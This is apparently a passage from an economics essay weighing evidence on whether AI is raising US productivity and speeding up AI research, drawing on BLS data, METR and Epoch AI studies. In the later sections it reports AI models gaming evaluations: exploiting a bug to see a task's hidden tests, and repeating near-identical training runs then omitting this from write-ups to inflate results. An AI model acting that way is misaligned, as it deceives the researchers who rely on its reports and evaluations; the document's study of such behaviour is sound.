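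The two-thirds figure still relied on an assumed return on IT, and later research made the part that came from chipmakers less certain. Working with Ana Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel found that chipmakers' profit margins had narrowed between 1995 and 2001, so part of the fall in chip prices came from lower margins instead of better technology.

The case for IT as a major cause of the late-1990s productivity revival is still stronger than the case against. Investment, industry productivity and national growth rose together, and the later slowdown was concentrated in many of the same industries. The weak results in manufacturing and the contrast with Europe are harder to reconcile with the broader claim that computers raise productivity wherever businesses buy them.

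The claim that computers had permanently raised productivity growth held up worst. Between 2005 and 2018, output per hour grew about 1.4% a year, slightly more slowly than in 1973–95. But the slowdown did not erase the earlier gains. After nine years of growth at 3.2% a year, American workers in 2004 produced about 16% more per hour than they would have at the old rate of 1.5%.

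## Is AI visible in the productivity statistics of 2025 and 2026?

American productivity growth has recovered from the slow pace of 2005–18. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, or about 0.9% in three months. Over the whole year it rose 2.1%.

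The quarterly figures are still as changeable as they were in the 1990s. Several have moved a long way since the start of 2026:

| Period | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, annual average | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 2025, annual average | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

On 5 March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published an estimate that US labor productivity grew 2.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025. By 24 March it had revised the estimate down to 1.8%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026).

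The estimate of 3.6% productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 will probably rise. It dates from 5 November, and on 24 November statisticians raised GDP growth for the same quarter to 4.3%, 0.9 points above the first estimate (Revell, 2026, *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter*). If hours stay the same and the extra output is spread evenly across the economy, productivity growth would be about 4.5% for the quarter and about 2.3% over the year.

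### Where the growth came from

Growth accounting gives a less exciting picture. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) divides labour productivity growth as follows:

| Contribution, points a year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| A more skilled workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total factor productivity | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labour productivity growth | 3.0% | 2.2% |

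Total factor productivity growth nearly halved in 2025, the year in which some economists first saw AI in the data.

Up to 2024, the last year with detailed figures, there had been no surge in equipment like the one in the late 1990s. Information processing equipment, which includes computers, added 0.3 percentage points to capital growth that year, down from 0.5 in 2022. Capital makes up about 39% of costs, so this equipment added roughly 0.12 points to output growth. Oliner and Sichel's estimate for computer hardware and communications equipment in 1996–99 was 0.77 points. Companies have spent far more on data centres since 2024, but the bureau's preliminary figures for 2025 do not separate computers from other equipment.

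Industry figures published on 20 November 2026 show that total factor productivity rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service. A year earlier, the count was 13 of 21. Labour productivity grew 4.4% in wholesale trade and 2.9% in retail trade in 2025, as output rose and hours fell in both. Both industries also contributed much to the productivity revival after 1995. But their gains in the 1990s came from competition and better management as well as computers, and industry totals can't separate the effect of AI from those causes now.

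AI's effect may be easier to see in the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. Output per worker in the whole economy rose 2.2%, compared with an average of 1.2%. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers but produces roughly 5% of GDP, so its extra 6 points of growth would add about 0.3 points to the national figure, nearly a third of the national improvement.

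The St. Louis Fed treats this as a possible early sign of AI, but it may reflect sales of AI more than its use. Data centres produce a lot with very few employees, so building more of them raises the sector's output per worker even if no one elsewhere works faster. Gordon made a similar distinction in 1999, when he traced the productivity revival to computer manufacturing.

### Brynjolfsson sees a take-off

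Brynjolfsson, who had reviewed the computer paradox in 1993, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the AI take-off was now visible. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Alex Imas, summarises the argument. Statisticians had just cut their count of American jobs by about 403,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade.

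His explanation is the J-curve: the economy is moving from complementary investment to harvest.

The figures have since become less favourable. Productivity growth for 2025 is now put at 2.1%, and nonfarm business output grew at an annual rate of only 1.5% in the fourth quarter. Removing 403,000 jobs from a count of about 160 million also gives output per worker only a one-time increase of a quarter of a percent. The timing fits poorly with the J-curve, which predicts that measured productivity will recover when complementary investment slows, because most companies have barely begun to reorganise around AI.

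Imas had written that the gains seen in studies of individual tasks were not yet showing up in national data. He changed his view in March 2026, after the revision of 5 March. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, had also been sceptical but adopted Brynjolfsson's view at the same time. Furman pointed to productivity growth of 2.8% over the previous year and 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, and to the growing number of studies of businesses.

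The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) explains that the revision lowered hours worked in every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025 and left output unchanged. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* gives a reason to doubt the lower hours. Statisticians correct the job count with state unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers and so tend to leave out unauthorised immigrants. If these immigrants are still working, GDP includes their output but the hours data leave out their work, so measured productivity is too high. The size of any such error is unknown, but it would make AI look more effective than it is, whereas economists in the 1990s mostly worried that the statistics missed output and so understated productivity.

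The 2.8% growth figure that Furman cited became 2.5% within three weeks, and growth over the latest four quarters is 2.1%. The log-odds formula used earlier for the 1990s shows that these years settle little about whether the trend has changed. Productivity grew 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. If we compare an old trend of 1.5% with a new one of 2.5%, and assume yearly swings of 1.2 points, these figures double the odds of the new trend, for example from 10 to 1 against to about 5 to 1 against. Starting the count in 2022, when productivity fell 1.5%, instead cuts the odds to a fifth of their initial value.

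### Slok and the Federal Reserve staff see little or nothing

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees no sign of AI in macroeconomic data on productivity, employment or inflation. His observation updates Solow's remark about computers and has the same weakness, because the effect may be too small to show up in the data.

A 2024 survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which Imas also summarises, gives a rough estimate of the expected effect. People who used generative AI at work said it saved them 5 to 6% of their hours, or about 1.4% when averaged over all workers. If workers had turned all of that time into extra output over two years, growth would have been 0.7 points a year higher, but some of them probably took the time as leisure. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected a contribution to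 total factor productivity of only 0.01 points in 2025. Ordinary swings of more than a point a year could hide any effect in this range, so Slok's observation is accurate but is weak evidence about whether AI works.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, finds that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Official figures support this timing. The averages published in March 2026 imply that labour productivity grew about 2.0% a year from 2019 to 2022 and 2.4% a year from 2022 to 2025. Roughly half of the improvement on the old rate of 1.5% therefore came before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022.

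Carollo and colleagues combine two arguments from the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel's argument about small shares applies because most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Griliches's argument about timing is good but not conclusive, because the pandemic distorted productivity in 2020–22 and one cause of fast growth could have faded as another took over. Carollo and colleagues still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects.

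They also report that measurement is harder now than in the 1990s, when computers were rapidly getting cheaper. Prices have jumped for memory chips and other data-centre supplies, and software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because the programs include new AI features. If so, the price indexes may be counting better software as inflation, as they did with the bank's cash machines, which would make the statistics understate real output.

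### Are firms just working off surplus staff?

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, offers an explanation other than AI for the productivity growth. Luck argues that companies kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and have been shrinking the surplus since. If a firm has 103 employees doing the work of 100 and lets three go, output per worker rises 3%, a one-time gain that requires no new technology.

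The main evidence is that output has grown about as fast as it did in 2013–19, while labour has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly. In 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year and hours increased too. Luck thinks the present looks more like the recovery after 2009. This argument is close to Gordon's account of 2002 and 2003, which attributed much of the productivity growth to companies cutting costs.

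Most of the fast productivity growth since 2022 could be a rebound from that year's fall. In 2022 hours rose 4.0% and output only 2.5%, so productivity ended the year about 3 points below where growth of 1.5% would have put it. From 2023 to 2025 it grew a total of 2.6 points more than it would have at that rate. But a rebound can't explain why growth since the end of 2019, including 2022, has averaged 2.2%. Luck also overstates the contrast when he writes that hours are falling. They rose 0.4% in 2025 and were roughly flat in the third quarter of 2026.

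Luck then compared industries, much as Stiroh had. He used six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022, or where productivity sped up. In Stiroh's test, by contrast, productivity had sped up more in industries that used computers heavily. The industries that had held on to the most staff through 2021 cut back most, which is the best evidence for Luck's explanation. However, the industry data on productivity stop in 2024, so they can't rule out an effect in 2025 or 2026. Imas thought in March 2026 that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, were still too new to appear in any figures.

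Luck's other piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. The San Francisco Fed adjusts total factor productivity for how hard firms are working their staff and machines, and the adjusted measure grew just 0.07% in the year to early 2026. Luck compares this with labour productivity growth of about 2.5% and concludes that the adjustment removes almost all of the growth. But labour productivity growth also includes the effects of capital deepening and a more skilled workforce, which together added 1.3 percentage points in 2025. The fair comparison is with unadjusted total factor productivity, which grew 0.8% that year, so the adjustment removes well under a percentage point.

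### Frey expects less than computers delivered

The economic historian Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, uses the same San Francisco series, but his main argument is about the technology. A spreadsheet does not invent arithmetic, and a search engine finds the document that was on the library shelf. AI produces the work itself and can be wrong in convincing ways, so someone who knows the subject has to check it. Frey calls this the verification tax:

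net time saved = time saved in producing a draft − time spent making sure it can be trusted

If AI saves a lawyer three hours on a motion and checking the citations takes two, the lawyer gains one hour, but if checking takes four, the lawyer loses an hour. Frey gives the example of the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion with invented citations that the opposing lawyers caught.

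Gordon argued in 2000 that the internet had less to offer than electricity or the car, and Frey is making the same kind of argument about AI. His argument fits the evidence on customer support, where answers are easy to judge and an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. His evidence on harder work is out of date. It comes from a trial by the research organisation METR, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. The amount of work needed to check AI output also depends on who does the checking. Where software can test the result automatically, as with much computer code, AI makes checking easier along with everything else. Frey accepts that gains are larger where outputs are easy to test, so his forecast depends on how much of the economy's work produces such outputs.

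### What companies report

In the early 1990s, evidence from firms was more favourable to computers than the national figures were. Evidence from firms about AI is mixed. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and others surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

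The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people, which would look much like Luck's surplus staff leaving in the national figures. The gain is also less than half a percentage point a year, so a strong sceptic would need about 50 years of national data to notice it, according to the log-odds formula.

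But executives' impressions could be wrong, as were those of the programmers in METR's trial, who believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down. A study of more than 12,000 European firms by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, which Imas describes, compared firms' results instead of asking for opinions. It found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, and by more in firms that also spent more on training. Brynjolfsson and Hitt had found much the same about computers and reorganisation. In both cases, well-run firms may be more likely to adopt the technology and make the other changes too, so good management may explain some of the larger gains.

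Software should be one of the first places to look for gains. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Bottlenecks could explain the difference. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 are coding and 64 are design, review and testing. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 hours and the whole release takes 77, so the team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 56% more.

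This is like a factory that installed new motors but kept its old shafts, and the remedy would be to reorganise the other 64 hours. Downloads did not rise in line with releases, so some of the extra software may be worth little or may take users from existing programs. Triplett's warning about counting new products also applies here.

### Nordhaus's tests for an acceleration

These readings all concern about a percentage point of growth. Some people expect AI to have a much larger effect and make growth keep accelerating. William Nordhaus worked out how to look for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2021.

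The idea is that computers and software might become good enough substitutes for labour that capital earns an ever larger share of income. When capital grows as fast as output, growth follows a simple rule:

growth of output per hour = total factor productivity growth ÷ labour's share of income

With total factor productivity growth of 1% a year and a labour share of 60%, output per hour grows 1.7% a year. It grows 5% at a labour share of 20%, and 20% at a labour share of 5%. When the labour share is that low, machines produce most of what is needed to make more machines, and scarce labour no longer limits growth. But if consumers spend a shrinking share of their money on information products as these get cheaper, sectors with slow productivity growth come to dominate the economy and overall growth does not accelerate sharply.

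Nordhaus derived seven tests from this model. Two pointed towards an acceleration, because capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising. The others did not, and he concluded that the acceleration was not near. The official figures for 2025 and 2026 allow a rough update of four of the seven tests.

| Sign of an acceleration | Recent figures | Present? |
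|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | 2.2% a year since 2019, the same as the average since 1947 | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Labour's share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947 | Yes |
| Capital grows faster than output | Capital 2.6% a year and output 2.7% in 2019–25; capital 2.7% and output 2.6% in 2025 alone | Barely, and only in 2025 |
| Wage growth keeps rising | Real hourly pay up 1.0% over the latest year | No |

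Labour's share, still 53.8% at the end of 2025, is the measure to watch. However, it can also fall because companies have more power to raise prices. With total factor productivity growth of 1%, a fall of less than a point in labour's share raises growth under the rule only from 1.86% to 1.89% a year. For an acceleration of the kind Nordhaus described, the share would have to fall by tens of points and capital would have to keep growing faster than output. Capital grew faster than output in 2007–19, when productivity growth was slow, and again in 2025, when the gap was only 0.1 points.

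## Do the old explanations apply to claims that AI is speeding up AI research?

National statistics can't show whether AI is speeding up AI research, because a handful of companies do most of that research. If AI had already doubled the pace of their work, US productivity figures would look almost the same.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, define AI research and development (R&D) as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. The disputed claim is that AI now makes this work go substantially faster, and increasingly so. The quantity in dispute is:

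speed-up from AI = pace of AI progress now ÷ pace it would have now without AI's help

Nobody can observe how fast research would be going without AI. The pace in an earlier year is only a rough substitute, because companies have since hired more people, bought more chips and found new methods. If progress is twice as fast as in 2024 but would have been 1.25 times as fast without AI, then AI has sped it up by a factor of 1.6.

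Few dispute that AI companies use AI heavily in their research, or that AI can produce major results. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and its AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The community behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. But these are single results on problems where a computer can check every step. They don't measure the pace of AI research, and a theorem about prime numbers or fluid flow doesn't improve the next AI model.

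### How much of the work does AI speed up?

In the 1980s computers were too small a share of costs to have a visible effect on national growth. Similar arithmetic applies to the parts of a research project. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor k, then:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

A project might need 10 days of coding and analysis and 10 days of waiting for an experiment to run, so that f is 0.5. If AI cuts the coding and analysis to one day, k is 10 and the project takes 11 days instead of 20. The formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, gives a total speed-up of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

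| Fraction of the work that AI speeds up | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 2.73 | 6.90 | 20 |

A researcher can therefore correctly report that AI writes code ten times as fast, even if the whole project goes less than twice as fast. But coding is a much larger part of AI research than computers were of American capital in the 1980s, when their small share made their effect almost impossible to see. For AI research, the small-share argument implies only a limit on the overall speed-up.

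The ceiling depends on f, which nobody has measured well. The research group Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are a useful start, but they don't measure f, which is a share of working time. Deciding which experiment is worth running may take longer than a dozen minor tasks.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to double. She treats capabilities as the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the two growth rates add. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year. If growth in computing power stays the same, algorithms must contribute three times as much as before to raise the total from two units to four. Cotra uses a range of two to three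 times to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

Her next step concerns the experiments needed to find better algorithms. She assumes that labour and computing power matter equally:

algorithmic progress = constant × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the gain in labour must by now be about tenfold.

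Unlike Amdahl's law, the square-root formula sets no limit on the speedup, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. That assumption is reasonable if researchers can choose their tests better or learn more from small ones. It fails if some ideas work only in very large models, because testing those ideas requires training such a model.

### What can people measure?

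No statistical agency publishes a data series on research output. People use substitutes, mainly the length of the tasks AI can complete, the efficiency of algorithms, and scores on standard AI tests, called benchmarks.

METR, the research organisation behind the trial with experienced programmers, measures task length by how long a skilled person would need. A model's score is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives these figures for leading models:

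| Year | Task length | Growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| 2023 | 4 minutes | 8 times |
| 2024 | 40 minutes | 10 times |
| 2025 | 6 hours | 9 times |
| Early 2026 | 12 hours | 2 times, in a few months |

This growth is very fast but not clearly accelerating, since the length multiplies by 8 to 10 in each full year. *METR Time Horizons* compares the recent pace with a longer history and does find an acceleration, from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to about tenfold more recently. It attributes this to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies were putting a rapidly growing share of their computing power into it, and the post predicts that progress will slow once that share is large.

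Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally by fitting straight and curved trends to four measures of capability and checking which trend best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which seemed to come from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. These studies make a good case that progress sped up, but they do not show that AI caused it, because a new training method invented without AI's help would have had the same effect.

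Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. This estimate is the closest equivalent to total factor productivity, because it compares what a model can do with the computing power it uses. But a single average can't show whether progress is accelerating. If progress had become twice as fast, efficiency would now be rising ninefold a year, because two years' progress would fit into one. Detecting that would require comparable estimates for successive years.

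Benchmarks provide the most direct evidence. Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into an index, and METR's staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining this and other internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

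METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the index would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and the speed-up from AI is 1.9 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.6. Using the estimate for all developers instead, the speed-up is about 1.3. The staff were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought other factors besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

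Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They can't easily see the acceleration either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone fit a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation fails only when the company's unreleased models are included. In the 1990s, by contrast, Gordon could use Oliner and Sichel's estimates and argue about what they meant.

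Even Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

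As with the slowdown after 1973, measurement error matters only if it is changing, and it may well be. The index will rise faster than general ability if companies increasingly train their models on the kind of problem that appears in benchmarks, and more slowly if the best models already answer nearly every question correctly.

Task lengths have become less reliable too. In June METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as exploiting a bug to see a task's hidden tests. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The update included more tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's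 staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The likely bias is therefore different from the one in the 1990s, when statisticians measured manufacturing well but missed much of what computers did in banks and offices. Measures of AI cover coding and mathematics best, and these are also what AI does best. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) uses the phrase "productivity paradox" for the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its economic impact.

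### Computing power, human review and reorganisation

Factories waited decades to benefit from electricity because buildings, machines and power stations all had to change. AI research also has to change in other ways to benefit from AI, but the delay should be shorter. As Toner and colleagues explain, researchers at AI companies know their models' strengths and weaknesses, and the companies develop new models partly for use in AI research. One employee told them he had used AI to produce about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

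Figures from Anthropic suggest that reorganisation has already begun. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The increase began in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of just suggesting it, and steepened in 2026, when Claude started to work on its own for longer. Engineers now mostly direct Claude and review its work. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

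Computing power is harder to reorganise around. In the 20-day project, once AI has cut the coding to one day, waiting for the experiment takes up 10 of the remaining 11 days. Shortening the project much further then requires faster experiments or fewer of them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that researchers have already doubled their pace without running into this limit, and that this rules out the most pessimistic views about the limit. He still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later. His argument depends on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration.

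People also have to check what AI produces, and a test by Epoch AI shows why. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours on graphics chips to invent a better training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the published method. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Epoch AI's report of 7 October 2026 put Fable 5 at 2%, and Owen and Bye say its method failed to improve performance.

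Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance alone would sometimes produce a high score. Sol's write-up left this out, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing. The researchers had to check every result themselves. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data also failed to match it, so carrying out an idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one.

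Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These tests are good evidence that the models couldn't replace researchers, although they cover only three research questions. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI speeds researchers up, because a model that can't invent a training method may still let someone with a good idea test it in a day instead of two weeks. METR's staff found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but they still estimated that progress had roughly doubled.

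### Do researchers misjudge the gain?

Roach suspected that managers bought computers without knowing what they were worth. Researchers may be making a similar mistake about AI, because work can go faster without becoming much more valuable.

In a METR survey conducted between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers estimated how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. On one version, they estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

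When people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, their speed can rise much more than the value of their work. Imagine a researcher who works 40 hours a week. AI helps her build an interactive chart of her data in 2 hours instead of 20, and she spends the other 38 hours on her usual work. Without AI, the same work would have taken 58 hours, so she is working 1.45 times as fast. But if the chart is worth only as much as 3 hours of her usual work, the value of her week has risen by 2.5%.

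Even the answers about value are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen AI users may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew that programmers in the 2025 trial had overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR was able to examine the work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

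A twofold gain in labour would also not be enough to double AI progress. Under Cotra's square-root formula, it would make algorithmic progress 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of all progress, total progress would be only 1.2 times as fast. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's estimate of the acceleration can be right only if Anthropic's staff gain far more than the people in the survey did. They may, since they have better models and use them more. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that some of them put the gain as high as 12 times in informal polls, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. In May METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff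 survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Experiments are better evidence than opinions, but they have become harder to run. In February METR (2026) described its attempt to repeat the 2025 trial with newer tools. 57 programmers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% among programmers from the first trial and 4% among new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

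METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. The tasks left in the experiment were therefore the ones where AI helped least. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

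If every good programmer insists on using AI, researchers cannot compare them with similar programmers who work without it. This was less of a problem for the firm studies of the 1990s, because Brynjolfsson and Hitt could compare companies that had many computers with companies that had few. Programmers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value the tools highly, but people can value a tool because it makes work more pleasant, even if it doesn't make them faster.

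### Why experts read the same evidence differently

Toner and colleagues' report came out of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. The participants included researchers from the leading AI companies, forecasters and policy experts. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

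- Explosion: AI takes over more and more of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next. The gain grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
- Fizzle: automation continues, but further improvements demand so much more effort that capabilities level off early.
- Amdahl's law: AI can't do some necessary tasks, and these hold back the overall pace.
- Expanding pie: progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

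In the formula, f approaches 1 in an explosion and stays well below 1 under Amdahl's law. A doubling of the pace fits either case, since it could be an early point on a steep curve or close to the most that AI can achieve by speeding up a little over half of the work.

The workshop concluded that new data may not resolve the disagreement. When AI was bad at operating a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a limit to its intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software around it and predicted rapid improvement. When AI automated more tasks, those who expected fast progress thought each success would speed up the next. The sceptics replied that the first tasks automated had been the easiest to describe and check, so success with them showed little about the rest.

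Both replies can be reasonable, but they can be tested only when somebody names a task that AI should fail at or a date by which it should succeed. Toner and colleagues recommend tracking more revealing signs than benchmark scores, such as how much computing power companies give to experiments designed by AI, and whether people keep finding new work that AI can't do. The companies hold most of that information and decide how much to publish.

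## How long could disagreement over AI-accelerated research last?

The dispute over computers lasted so long because their effect on productivity was at first too small to see and then took about five years to recognise. The dispute over whether AI is speeding up research may go through the same two stages, but probably much faster.

### How long would the effect be too small to see?

Suppose an AI company's benchmark index would rise 4 points a quarter without AI's help, with random swings that have a standard deviation of 2 points. The 4 points are close to the earlier pace of Anthropic's index. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts that index's recent trend at 29 points a year, and dividing by METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration gives about 15 a year, or just under 4 a quarter. The 2 points are invented. The log-odds formula used for the 1990s then gives the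 time someone would need to move from odds of 10 to 1 against a speed-up to odds of 10 to 1 in favour.

| Speed-up from AI | Extra points a quarter | Shift ÷ noise | Quarters of data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | about 920 | about 230 years |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 37 | about 9 years |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 9 | about 2¼ years |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 or 3 | about 7 months |

A 5% speed-up would be as hard to detect as the contribution of computers in the 1980s. But AI's contribution can quickly grow larger than that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. At the imaginary company, the first speed-up would take about 14 years to detect and the second about 14 months.

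As with productivity, swings that last several periods make the real wait longer. If one new training method raises results for four quarters, those quarters count as roughly one observation, and the wait grows from the 2¼ years in the table to nine years.

Frequent model releases reduce only some kinds of noise in measurements of AI progress. More models will average out the errors if tests score each one a little too high or too low. But when progress itself is uneven, dividing a year into months gives twelve noisier figures and no more information about the year's pace.

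### What if people accept the acceleration but not the cause?

If AI assistance and a new training method would each double the pace of progress, another year at the doubled pace doesn't favour either explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist made this objection in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. He accepts that Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. But OpenAI's rate of improvement had risen by about as much in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were still too weak to be the cause. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

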